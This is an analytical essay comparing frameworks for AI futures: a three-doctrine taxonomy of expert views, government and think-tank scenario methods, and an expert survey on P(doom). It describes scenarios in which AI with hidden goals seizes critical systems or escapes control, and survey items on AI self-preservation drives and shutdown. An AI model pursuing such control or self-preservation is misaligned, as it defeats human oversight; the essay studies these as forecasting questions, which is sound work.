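The most important omission is a future in which superintelligence is controlled but no actor dominates. Rivals might stay close by copying one another, or each might threaten to sabotage any project that looked like a bid for dominance. A government that expected this future would have good reason to focus on treaties, inspections and crisis hotlines. A government that accepted the dominance doctrine would instead try to win the race, while one that accepted the replacement doctrine would consider the stakes ordinary.

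Some existing views fit the unnamed rows better than they fit the doctrine they are grouped under. The extinction doctrine includes the gradual loss of control to many AI systems, even if none of them could defeat the others. The dominance doctrine's list of decisive weapons includes drone swarms and cyberweapons, which a state could conceivably build without superintelligence.

The word "soon" leaves another gap, because someone who expects superintelligence in 2060, and expects it to kill everyone, agrees with the replacement doctrine about the pace of progress and the extinction doctrine about the result. A ban is also hard to place. ControlAI, a campaign group that employs two of the paper's authors, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. If a ban succeeded, the world might look much as the replacement doctrine predicts, but for political reasons.

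A reader who commented on the authors' online summary named two further views. Some people want humans to merge with AI to greatly increase human intelligence. Others think a superintelligence could reliably hold values that aren't human but are benign enough to leave people a reasonable future. The commenter noticed that people who find one of these feasible are often inclined to accept the other, and wasn't sure whether to count them as one group or two.

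Both views complicate the question about control. If a person and an AI have merged, it is unclear who controls whom. A benign AI that nobody controls would break the extinction argument at its fourth step, since it could pursue its own goals and still leave people what they need. Readers of the Five Worlds list, a quite different taxonomy, also found no obvious place in it for cyborgs.

### One man in three doctrines

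Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, appears under all three doctrines. Amadori and colleagues cite him several times under dominance, and under extinction they list his estimate of a 10 to 25% chance of catastrophe. They also say that he and Altman can embody replacement in their essays about a good future.

One of the dominance citations is to Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay about the Chinese company DeepSeek. The preprint quotes his words "temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" to support its claim that even a small lead would become insurmountable. But Amodei wrote that there was "at least the possibility" of this and that it was unclear whether such a lead would last. He was describing a world in which China can't get millions of advanced chips and the lead belongs to the United States and its allies, with several American companies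 able to build the most powerful models. He also described a world in which China does get the chips and both sides have such models, which begins in the grid's largest unnamed cell, though he doubted that the balance would hold indefinitely.

Other readers have dropped the same qualifications. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* described the essay as presenting a choice between world domination by an all-powerful American AI and by an all-powerful Chinese one, then quoted the passage containing "at least the possibility". In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark treats the "entente" that Amodei favours as the strategy that others privately call "hegemony" or "crush China". Amadori and colleagues are more careful, saying that some holders of the dominance doctrine hope a coalition of democracies will win and then negotiate, but don't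 confidently predict success.

The extinction citation is weaker. The paper introduces its list as estimates of the risk of human extinction from losing control of superintelligence. But in the longer quotation in the preprint, Amodei was estimating the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of human civilization. His estimate combined the risk from the model itself with the risk that people or nations misuse it or that it leads to conflict. The list mentions misuse, but the preprint later prints a shorter version of the quotation that leaves out both misuse and conflict. It credits this version to a different podcast and uses it to show that dominance supporters agree with the extinction doctrine about loss of control.

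The replacement citation is to "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei's 2024 essay on how AI could go well. In it, he imagines AI defeating most diseases and lifting billions of people out of poverty within 5 to 10 years.

Amodei may have three labels because he hedges. At a later event he gave a 25% chance that things go badly, which TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* reports together with a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". Hedging explains why someone who expects AI to go well also appears in a list of catastrophe estimates. It doesn't explain his place under replacement, because neither outcome sounds like a future of gradual, limited change.

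Amodei's texts also address different questions. The DeepSeek essay argues for export controls, so it concentrates on military competition, while *Machines of Loving Grace* is about benefits. Its long sequel about dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology*, appeared in January 2026 and says that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" without clearly being mature enough to use it. In his review, *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the sequel entirely consistent with Amodei's previous statements. Someone who sorted Amodei by *Machines of Loving Grace* alone would probably choose a different doctrine from someone who sorted him by the sequel alone, although his views may not have changed.

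This can't be the whole explanation, because the paper cites "Machines of Loving Grace" for both dominance and replacement. Its evidence for dominance is a passage in which democracies turn their lead in AI into a lasting one, an "eternal 1991". Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* also found in the essay both a century of scientific progress within about a decade and perhaps lasting Western hegemony. In 1991 the United States had no equal, but other countries were still sovereign. The paper doesn't say whether a return to that situation would count as one actor's dominance or as the survival of the existing order, so the essay can fit both definitions.

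The criteria for replacement also contradict each other. The paper says that in this doctrine AI mostly takes over existing roles and does not produce technological breakthroughs on its own, but it lists a doubled human lifespan and cures for most diseases among the doctrine's boldest predictions. It ties the doctrine to slower progress, but counts Altman and Amodei as exceptions who expect dramatic progress within a few years. Including them removes the first premise of the replacement argument, so the doctrine needs another explanation for why extremely capable AI would leave states and markets intact. The paper's online summary says that the doctrine assumes AI will soon plateau, which would exclude both men.

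The criteria are therefore mainly at fault, and the paper's selective quotation makes the problem worse. Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things in 2026 or 2027. On control, he wrote in 2025 that he would bet on reliable methods for diagnosing problems inside advanced models within 5 to 10 years, which could be too late by his own dates. On a decisive advantage, he thought a lasting lead was possible. His answers to the three questions are consistent with one another, but no single doctrine describes them.

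### How far the sorting can be trusted

Amadori and colleagues say they surveyed expert statements, with an emphasis on primary sources, and that the views "fit naturally into three categories". They don't explain how they chose the experts or the statements, give rules for assigning a statement to a doctrine, or report whether a second person checked the assignments. They also give no counts, so readers can't check their claims that extinction is the most commonly predicted outcome within one doctrine, or that "virtually all" experts who expect superintelligence soon think an unaligned one would be uncontrollable.

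The preprint includes the quotation behind most attributions, so readers can find cases like the shortened podcast remark. The conference version replaces the quotations with numbered references, some with the wrong year. For example, it dates Amodei's DeepSeek essay to 2024, although he published it in January 2025. Dates matter when a study sorts people by their texts, because people change their minds. The paper notes that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, raised his estimate of catastrophe from 20% in 2021 to 80% in 2023.

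A stricter study would choose the people and texts and write down the questions before anyone started reading. Two readers would then independently answer the questions for each text, with "doesn't say" allowed as an answer. That option would keep them from counting an essay about AI's benefits as a prediction that nothing will go wrong.

The authors also work for organizations that have taken a side. Alex Amadori and Andrea Miotti are at ControlAI, which states on its website that superintelligence could arrive before 2030, that no method exists to control it, and that it could cause human extinction. Since mid-2025, ControlAI has briefed over 100 members of the US Congress and staff on this risk and the need for a global prohibition. Eva Behrens and Gabriel Alfour are at Conjecture, an AI company that Alfour co-founded. In *Our Story*, Conjecture calls control the core problem of advanced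 AI and says it builds controllable systems. It also criticizes the industry for trying to reach superintelligence by scaling up black-box models as fast as possible.

Alfour and Miotti also helped write *The Compendium*, a text in the sample that argues that AI threatens humanity with extinction. The conference paper cites it four times in its extinction section. The reference list names only their co-author Connor Leahy, who co-founded Conjecture and now leads ControlAI's work in the United States.

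None of this shows that the sorting is wrong. The paper lists its authors' affiliations and presents dominance and replacement without trying to refute them. But the positions of the authors' employers are a good reason to check how the paper uses statements about extinction. ControlAI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, a page about its work in late 2023, says the major AI labs admit to a 10 to 25% chance that AGI wipes out humanity. The page doesn't name a source, but the range matches Amodei's. If he is the source, ControlAI has presented one executive's estimate of several kinds of catastrophe as the whole industry's estimate of extinction.

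Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that some experts, such as Aschenbrenner, Eliezer Yudkowsky and LeCun, fit one doctrine fairly cleanly, while others don't. Many supporters of the dominance doctrine see a significant chance of catastrophe, and some supporters of the extinction doctrine agree with them about the race between superpowers but think it makes losing control more likely. In the same paragraph, the paper cites Aschenbrenner as a dominance supporter who fears loss of control, so even he fits less cleanly than it suggests.

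The paper defends the framework as a way to think about experts' individual positions, predictions and beliefs, which is a more modest use than sorting the experts themselves. The framework serves this purpose fairly well. A reader who knows the premises can see that evidence that AI is dangerous won't persuade someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away, and that a dominance supporter may take it as a reason to hurry.

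The paper also argues that these differences matter between governments. A country that believes in dominance might take extreme measures to stop a rival's AI programme, which a country that believes in replacement would find unnecessary and provocative. The paper quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had disagreed vastly about how destructive the weapons were.

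Other writers have divided the same public debate into different groups. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) separates people who worry about far-future risks from people alarmed by the practical problems that chatbots and deepfakes already cause. Most of the second group would fall under the replacement doctrine in the later paper, along with investors enthusiastic about AI. Tegmark divides the AI safety community by strategy. One of his two camps argues that superintelligence is inevitable, so its own side had better build it safely. A person could join that camp because they fear extinction or because they want dominance. Researchers have used surveys to find out whether experts really form such groups.

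### "Near-term" and "long-term"

An older division of the field has a similar fault. Researchers on the ethics and social effects of AI often describe themselves or their rivals as working on "near-term" or "long-term" issues. Near-term examples include biased algorithms and accidents with self-driving cars, and the usual long-term example is superintelligence. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that these two labels combine four separate choices:

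- **Capabilities:** whether to study today's AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- **Impacts:** whether to study immediate effects on society or effects much further in the future.
- **Certainty:** whether to work on well-understood problems or on speculative ones.
- **Extremity:** whether to consider harms of every size or concentrate on the largest.

A single author can define near-term AI issues by time and long-term ones by technology. Prunkl and Whittlestone quote a career guide by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, which defines near-term issues as those society is "grappling with today" and long-term issues as those that depend on much more advanced AI. An old AI system could have effects that last a century, which don't clearly fit either definition.

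Prunkl and Whittlestone think that researchers neglect such questions as a result, for instance whether current algorithms might make inequality permanent or slowly change what people expect of privacy. The two labels also draw attention away from the next 5 to 10 years, and from systems that are better than today's but well short of AGI. Prunkl and Whittlestone place their own research in this area, on the medium- and long-term effects of current and slightly more advanced AI, so they have an interest in the conclusion too.

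The labels can also lead people to argue against positions their opponents don't hold. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence by citing a survey in which experts didn't expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument didn't depend on superintelligence being imminent. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the actual disagreement was more about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem at that time.

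The same confusion can affect the three doctrines, as the treatment of Andrew Ng shows. Amadori and colleagues cite him under the replacement doctrine because he expects AGI to be many decades away. Prunkl and Whittlestone quote his comparison of worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, which they read as doubt that anyone can usefully work on the problem yet. An earlier arrival date would challenge the forecast, but the doubt about useful work could still hold if researchers had no idea how to make a future system safe.

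Like Amadori and colleagues, Prunkl and Whittlestone chose their quotations themselves and didn't count them. This matters less for Prunkl and Whittlestone's argument, because a few conflicting definitions are enough to show that people use a term inconsistently, though not to show which doctrines are the main ones.

They ask researchers to say which meaning of "near-term" or "long-term" they intend, state the assumptions behind their priorities, and find out what others assume. Some of these assumptions concern moral questions, such as whether people alive today have a stronger claim to help than future generations, or whether the worst off should come first, and others concern factual questions, such as how fast AI will improve.

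Their approach is harder to use than two labels. Even if each of the four choices had only two answers, there would be 16 combinations, and they insist that each choice is a matter of degree. Their own diagram plots only capabilities and impacts, and they admit that no two-dimensional chart can fully show why people have the priorities they do.

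## Building scenarios by combining uncertainties

Amadori and colleagues built their three doctrines from what experts had written. Scenario planners usually start instead with the factors they are unsure about. They decide what values each factor could take and work out which futures those values produce, whether or not anybody has argued for them. They can use one factor, cross two, or combine many and discard most of the results. Using more factors produces more futures, but the planners then have to decide which ones to drop, and they can rarely do that by logic alone.

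### One ordered axis

The simplest method is to take one uncertain factor and mark a few points along its range. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) did this in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Their factor is how far the most advanced AI systems will have improved by 2030.

| Scenario | Tasks AI can do in 2030 | What people still do |
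|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Many tasks that take a person hours | Write detailed prompts, supply context, check the results |
| Progress Slows | Well-defined tasks that take hours or days | Define the task and review important decisions |
| Progress Continues | Many professional digital tasks that take up to a month | Set the direction and the limits |
| Progress Accelerates | Cognitive tasks at or above human level | Collaborate where necessary |

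Hobbs and colleagues first reviewed research on what could speed up or slow down progress, such as whether larger models keep improving and how much AI helps its own developers. They interviewed nine specialists, mostly academics in computer science and robotics, and a larger OECD expert group reviewed the drafts. To make the scenarios concrete, they scored each one on nine OECD indicators, from language to robotic intelligence. A score of 5 means roughly human level, and the best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on every indicator. These scores barely change in Progress Stalls. In Progress Accelerates, seven of them reach 5 and the two for physical skills reach 4.

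Hobbs and colleagues also extrapolated the length of task that AI can complete more than half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. For Progress Stalls, they assumed that this length would double once more and then stop, which gives 4 hours for software engineering in 2030. For Progress Accelerates, they assumed that each doubling would come 10% faster than the last, which gives more than a month. They used information up to October 2025, and the 4-hour estimate was out of date by the time the OECD published the paper in February 2026. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) puts this length at 12 hours by that month.

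A single axis shows how far AI gets but not why. Progress might stall because the technology reaches its limits, because investors leave, or because governments or a wary public hold it back. AI-Fizzle, in the Five Worlds scheme, does not distinguish between these causes, and the distinction matters to anyone who wants to know how long a stall would last.

The method also makes all abilities move together. Hobbs and colleagues assumed that capabilities would keep improving at their current relative rates, then added two variants to each scenario to loosen this assumption. In "AI as a Narrow Tool", for example, progress stalls overall, but problem solving still rises from 2 to 3 because of gains in fields like coding and mathematics. The two variants of "Progress Accelerates" are AGI and superintelligence.

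Hobbs and colleagues say the set is not exhaustive, even with the variants. For example, AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then stop, which would combine two of the scenarios. The experts they consulted mostly expected something like Progress Slows or Progress Continues, though all of them considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to the scenarios. Wack's worry that readers settle on the middle of a scale probably still applies, though this set has two middle scenarios instead of one.

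### Two crossed axes

Planners who want to show that the same technology can have different effects need a second factor. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) combines the pace of AI progress with workers' readiness, meaning how widespread AI-related skills are. Each factor has two values, giving four scenarios.

| | Few workers are ready | Most workers are ready |
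|---|---|---|
| **Exponential AI progress** | The Age of Displacement | Supercharged Progress |
| **Incremental AI progress** | Stalled Progress | Co-Pilot Economy |

In The Age of Displacement, businesses automate faster than people can retrain, and unemployment soars. AI advances just as rapidly in Supercharged Progress, but workers move into new occupations, such as directing groups of AI agents, which partly contains the job losses. A set of scenarios with AI progress as its only axis would have merged these two futures.

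Scenarios with similar names can describe different futures. In the OECD's Progress Stalls, AI stops improving, whereas in the World Economic Forum's Stalled Progress, AI improves steadily but a shortage of skills limits growth. None of the Forum's scenarios has AI stop improving, because the low end of its axis is incremental progress.

Any factor without its own axis is tied to the four scenarios and can't vary independently. In the case of regulation, governments fail to keep up with AI in both of the exponential scenarios, while early investment in AI governance helps some countries in the Co-Pilot Economy. A company planning for rapid progress under effective rules would find no scenario for it, although the Forum never says that such a future is impossible.

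The two factors also affect each other. A training system that keeps up when tools change every five years might fail when they change every six months. Workers in Supercharged Progress are ready only because governments have radically redesigned education by 2030, a much greater demand than any in the Co-Pilot Economy.

Adding a third axis with two values would produce eight futures and make the diagram hard to draw. Planners who want more factors usually work from a list of combinations instead of a diagram.

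### Thirty-two combinations and a vote

Morphological analysis means listing every combination of the values of several factors, then removing those that don't fit together. The UK's Government Office for Science, which works under the government's chief scientific adviser, used it for the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024). The work began in 2023, and the office consulted over 70 experts for it and a related paper on AI risks. The Government Office for Science later described the procedure, which went roughly as follows:

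1. The team chose five critical uncertainties, meaning factors that are both important and hard to predict. They were capability, access to AI systems, safety, level of use, and geopolitics.
2. It defined two plausible extremes for each factor in 2030, which gave 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations.
3. It compared each extreme with every other and removed combinations that were implausible or incoherent, which left 13.
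4. Experts voted for the five combinations they considered most diverse and informative.
5. The team wrote a full narrative for each of the five.

The third step is manageable because the team can compare extremes in pairs. Five factors form ten pairs, and each pair has four combinations of extremes, so the team makes only 40 comparisons. Rejecting one pair of extremes rules out 8 of the 32 combinations of all five factors.

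The vote also had a large effect on the final set of scenarios, since thirteen combinations can form 1,287 different sets of five. The experts chose for variety and usefulness, so their choice doesn't show which futures they thought most likely. The eight combinations they left out had also passed the coherence check.

The Government Office for Science scored the finished scenarios from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on each factor, with geopolitics expressed as global cooperation.

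| Scenario | Access | Safety | Capability | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI "Wild West" | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Many of the scores lie between the extremes, so the writers departed somewhat from the original combinations. Cooperation never scores above 3, which means a department using this set could not test a plan against a world where countries work closely together.

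### The 2026 edition

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science published a new set of scenarios based on six uncertainties: capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement, and global cooperation. The first edition had treated labour displacement as part of the level of use. The team separated the two in response to peer reviewers' comments, so that a scenario could combine wide use of AI with small job losses.

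The scores again run from 1 to 5, but the team set them relative to the present and to what could plausibly happen by 2030. A capability score of 1 still means AI substantially better than the systems of 2026. The five scenarios fall under three trajectories, which are in effect ordered by capability. The other factors divide the first two trajectories into separate scenarios.

| Capability by 2030 | Scenario | What happens |
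|---|---|---|
| Progress slows, and AI beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn | Organisations limit AI's autonomy, the economy gains little, and defences contain most harms |
| | Open Frontier | Freely downloadable models nearly match the best private ones, job losses are considerable, and malicious use is widespread |
| Progress continues, and AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Augmented Growth | People stay involved in most work, many new jobs appear, and allies agree on safety standards |
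| | Transformation Economy | AI is generally safe but replaces many cognitive workers, and most of the profits go abroad |
| Progress takes off, and AI beats experts at nearly all cognitive tasks | Take-Off | The United States and China race each other, and AI systems with hidden goals gain control of critical systems |

The office says it used the same method as before, but its methodology chapter gives numbers only for the first edition. Six factors with two extremes each would make 64 combinations, but the chapter doesn't include how many of these the team considered, how many passed a coherence check, or whether experts voted again. According to the chapter, the team reviewed the uncertainties, rewrote the evidence and updated the axes, which became the framework for the new scenarios. Many themes carried over from the first edition, and the team added Augmented Growth to balance risks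 and opportunities. The five new scenarios therefore look more like a thorough revision of the old set than a fresh selection, although experts did test the narratives in workshops and peer review.

The revision lost some combinations. In the first edition, Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge scored 5 for capability and 4 for safety. In the new edition, only Take-Off has the highest level of capability, and in that scenario AI escapes control. A defence planner who accepted the dominance doctrine would want to examine extremely capable AI that obeys its owner, but none of the five scenarios includes such a system.

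The combination of high capability and low use also became rarer in the new scenarios. An earlier scenario, Unpredictable Advanced AI, had scored 5 for capability and 2 for use. The office acknowledges that its new scenarios generally assume that better AI leads to more adoption, and that laws, costs or habits could prevent this.

### Nine yes-or-no questions

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, combined more factors and published more detail about its method. Its team worked on the project from August 2024 to April 2025. The team began with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI, then kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible.

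Most of the rejected factors either mattered mainly through their effect on another factor ("upstream") or mostly followed from one ("downstream"). A Chinese blockade of Taiwan was upstream because it would affect the supply of chips and the chance of an arms race. Job losses were downstream because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes.

The UK team made the opposite decision about jobs. Its Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios have similar AI capabilities and differ largely in whether AI replaces workers or assists them. The centre's nine factors can't represent this difference.

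The centre also rejected decisive strategic advantage as a separate factor, because superintelligence seemed likely to provide that advantage. This made it harder to find a future in which people control superintelligence but nobody gains a decisive lead. This future is also missing from the three doctrines.

The team then turned each of the nine remaining factors into a yes-or-no question.

| Factor | The answer is "yes" if |
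|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI reliably completes well-defined tasks of more than five steps that are common in low- to average-paid jobs |
| Automated AI research | AI could make the whole process of AI research at least three times as fast |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools can prevent large-scale misuse |
| Scalable alignment | Someone knows how to make AI share its developer's goals even when people can no longer judge its work |
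| Narrow US lead | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10<sup>27</sup> calculations |
| Escalating US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched huge projects to win a race for decisive strategic advantage |
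| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have bound themselves to restrict the most advanced AI |

Nine questions with two answers each give 2<sup>9</sup>, or 512, combinations. The centre's page prints four rules for removing some of them.

| Combination removed | The centre's reason |
|---|---|
| No automated research and no scalable alignment | Misalignment is less of a concern when AI is less capable |
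| A clear front-runner, a narrow US lead and no agreement | The first two can't both be true without an agreement |
| Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse | Futures with misuse are more relevant to policy |
| Escalating rivalry without automated research | Governments would probably not treat AI as a security priority |

The page doesn't give the number of combinations the rules leave, but it can be calculated because the factors fall into separate groups. The front-runner, the US lead and the agreement have 8 combinations, and the rules exclude one, leaving 7. Open-weight models and guardrails have 4, and the rules exclude one, leaving 3. If research is automated, alignment and rivalry can each be yes or no, which allows 4 combinations. If it isn't, the rules allow only 1, so this group has 5. No rule mentions economically useful agents, so both answers remain possible.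 Multiplying 7 × 3 × 5 × 2 gives 210 combinations.

The rule about front-runners, the only one that mainly concerns consistency, removed 64 of the 302 excluded combinations. The team removed the other 238 because it found them implausible or not relevant enough.

The team's judgement about rivalry is open to challenge. The centre defines rivalry as escalating when governments launch huge projects. Governments that expect automated research could launch such projects years before anyone achieves it.

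### Two rules that conflict with their definitions

The table of factors defines a narrow US lead as less than a year, but the text of the rule describes it as at least a year. The rule works only with the table's definition, because if one American developer is at least a year ahead of everyone, the US lead over China can't be under a year. Under the other definition, a clear American front-runner would be consistent with a large US lead, and the rule would have nothing to exclude. The rule applies only when there is no international agreement, because with one, the front-runner could be a joint project of many countries.

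If a Chinese developer were a year ahead of everyone, however, the table's definition would put the leading American company's lead at "less than a year", because that company would be behind. Taken literally, the rule therefore also removes every future with a runaway Chinese leader and no agreement.

The wording of the rule about open-weight models contradicts its formula. The centre writes that it left out futures with powerful open models but no large-scale misuse. The formula beside this sentence sets guardrails to 0, meaning that they fail, so it would remove the futures with misuse and keep those without it. The centre almost certainly intended the wording, because one of its published stories, Decentralised Mayhem, is about criminals using an open model for a wave of cyberattacks.

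Correcting the formula wouldn't completely solve the problem, because the guardrails question concerns closed models and biological design tools. Those safeguards could hold while somebody misused an open model. No combination of answers to the nine questions exactly describes a harmless open model.

These conflicts affect which combinations remain, but not how many. On either reading, each rule removes one combination from its group, leaving 210.

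The rule about alignment is consistent with its definition but has an odd result. It removes futures with neither automated research nor scalable alignment, so in every remaining future where AI can't automate research, somebody has solved alignment. The team probably saw no need to distinguish between futures with and without scalable alignment when AI can't automate research.

### From 210 combinations to ten endings

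The four rules left 210 combinations, which the team still had to reduce to about ten stories. Some of these combinations are strange. In 84 of them, AI can triple the speed of AI research but can't reliably do a routine six-step office task. This isn't strictly impossible, because AI's abilities are uneven, but few planners would spend time on it.

The team next looked for broad stories among the remaining combinations. It defined a story about conflict between the United States and China by automated research, a narrow American lead and no agreement. Twenty-four of the 210 combinations have all three features. The team asked whether differences among such combinations, such as in open-weight models or scalable alignment, would change what the story meant for decisions. If a difference didn't seem important enough for its own scenario, the team covered it in another one.

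Another team might have grouped the futures differently. For example, someone who thinks that alignment determines whether the outcome is dominance or extinction would put futures with and without alignment in separate scenarios.

The centre says it had no fixed target for the number of scenarios, but it expected about ten to be manageable and set ten as the maximum. The process produced ten initial narratives. The final set has five scenarios, called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff, each with two endings.

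Experts and events shaped those endings as much as the combinations did. In the first draft of Arms Race, the team assumed competition would lead to open conflict. Outside experts suggested the world might stay divided for a long time without war, so the team wrote both versions. It revised an ending of Takeoff after DeepSeek and other Chinese companies released strong open models. The team also estimated computing power for each scenario, starting with annual growth of 2.5 times in Plateau and 3.5 times in Takeoff. It chose these numbers to match the stories, so they make the scenarios easier to compare but are not evidence for them.

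The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, the public version of the study, first presents the scenarios on just two axes: fast or gradual progress, and centralised or decentralised development. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, admit that these axes are "not precisely defined" and the positions approximate. Two axes give only four corners, so at least two of the five scenarios must share one. Anyone who saw only the diagram could reasonably think the centre had used the World Economic Forum's method, and would miss factors such as alignment and international agreements.

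### Letting experts score the combinations

A team can also ask outside experts to rate possible conditions before combining them into scenarios. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, divided the future of AI into 14 dimensions, such as the speed of change, race dynamics and international governance. Each dimension had several possible conditions, 47 in all. They surveyed specialists from the public and private sectors, who rated the impact and likelihood of each condition.

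The study gives the number of possible futures as 15,116,544. This figure comes from combining four dimensions that have four conditions each with ten that have three each. Those dimensions have 46 conditions in total, one fewer than the study states. One more condition would raise the number of futures to between 18.9 and 20.2 million. The discrepancy makes no practical difference because nobody could examine that many futures individually.

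Kilian and colleagues instead compared conditions in pairs, as the UK team had with its extremes. Pairing each of the 46 conditions with those from other dimensions gives only 981 pairs. The researchers removed pairs whose conditions contradicted each other, then used the remaining pairs' scores to group futures into clusters.

Checking conditions only in pairs can miss a contradiction among three. Under the centre's rule about front-runners, for example, a clear front-runner, a narrow American lead and no international agreement can't all occur together, though any two of them can. The centre therefore checked triplets as well as pairs.

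Another weakness is that Kilian and colleagues scored each pair by averaging its two conditions' ratings, which makes a pair look too likely when one condition is improbable. If one condition has an 80% chance and the other has a 20% chance, their average is 50%, but the chance of both happening can't exceed 20%, and it is 16% if they are independent. The respondents used a rating scale rather than percentages, but averaging their ratings causes the same problem.

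The survey results suggested more uncertainty about a single powerful AI agent and more confidence in a world with many interacting AI systems. Respondents also showed increased concern about alignment failures and AI that seeks influence. A world with many AI systems that nobody fully controls is one of the combinations the three doctrines leave unnamed, and these results give some reason to take it seriously. The answers date from 2022 or earlier, before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT, and may be a poor guide to what the same specialists would answer now.

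### Left out, but not because they are unlikely

The teams themselves considered some of the missing futures plausible. The Government Office for Science deliberately left largely favourable scenarios out of the first UK set, because it wanted to challenge policymakers and because most of the experts it spoke to thought a good outcome would require government action. It also excluded any new action by the UK government, so that departments could test their own policies against the scenarios. It warned that a more positive future was not implausible, and that it was implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030.

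The team added Augmented Growth, a scenario with an economic boom and many new jobs, to the second edition for better balance. Its absence from the first edition was an editorial choice, not a forecast.

Selection can also create patterns that look like findings. In the first UK set, both scenarios with the highest access score have a safety score of 1 or 2, and all three with the lowest access score have a safety score of 4 or 5. Eight of the original 32 combinations had both wide access and good safety, but none became a scenario, either because it failed the coherence check or because the experts preferred others. The pattern therefore doesn't show that open AI is dangerous and closed AI is safe.

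The Centre for Future Generations excluded a similar future, in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse. It did so because misuse was more relevant to policy and the team wanted fewer scenarios, "not because it is unlikely". This rule removed 70 combinations that its other three rules would have kept, leaving 210 instead of 280.

One published ending, A Bright Winter, comes fairly close to the lost scenario, in which the most powerful models are free to download and cause little harm. In this ending, cheap open models help people around the world, and large organisations defend themselves well against a rise in cybercrime. But companies mostly release older or smaller models.

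A ministry considering a ban on powerful open models might consult both sets of scenarios and find that such models cause serious trouble in each. It could mistake this for independent agreement between the two teams, when both had favoured difficult futures. To estimate what would be lost under a ban, the ministry would have to write the missing scenario itself.

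## Whether experts' survey answers fall into separate groups

Amadori and colleagues chose which statements to read before sorting experts into doctrines. In a survey, everyone answers the same questions, so the answers can help show whether experts form separate groups or are spread along a scale that someone has divided into categories.

### Field's survey of 111 experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) tried to explain why AI experts differ so much about the risk of catastrophe. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people with training or experience in machine learning, and about 10% replied. Most of those emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Field added about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety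 researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

Respondents rated how well they knew four machine-learning concepts and four AI safety concepts. They said when they thought people should build AGI, defined here as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. They also rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). To write the statements, Field used a language model to extract objections from 42 earlier interviews with AI experts, then reworded the nine main ones. Finally, respondents read one of four short texts, assigned at random, and rated the statements again.

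Field concluded that experts cluster into two viewpoints, one treating AI as a "controllable tool" and the other as an "uncontrollable agent". Five of the nine statements define these viewpoints. The last three columns of the table give average ratings.

| Statement | Viewpoint | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | Tool | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
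| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | Tool | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | Tool | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | Agent | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Agent | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The abstract gives the last percentage as 78%. Either way, a large majority accepted that catastrophe is a proper concern for technical researchers.

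Safety researchers differ most from the rest, but there were very few of them. Field says they made up 9.3% of the sample, which would be about ten people out of 111. But the percentages for all the professions fit a total of 86 better, and every average in the safety column is a multiple of one-seventh. The column therefore probably covers seven people, most of them from one fellowship.

### Clusters of beliefs

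The "clusters" in Field's survey are beliefs that tend to go together. Field calculated the correlation between each pair of answers, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely they rise and fall together, and linked two answers if their correlation was statistically significant and at least 0.25. For example, people who thought of AI as a tool also tended to think that humans could switch it off and that others exaggerated the risks. Field did not sort the respondents themselves into groups by computer.

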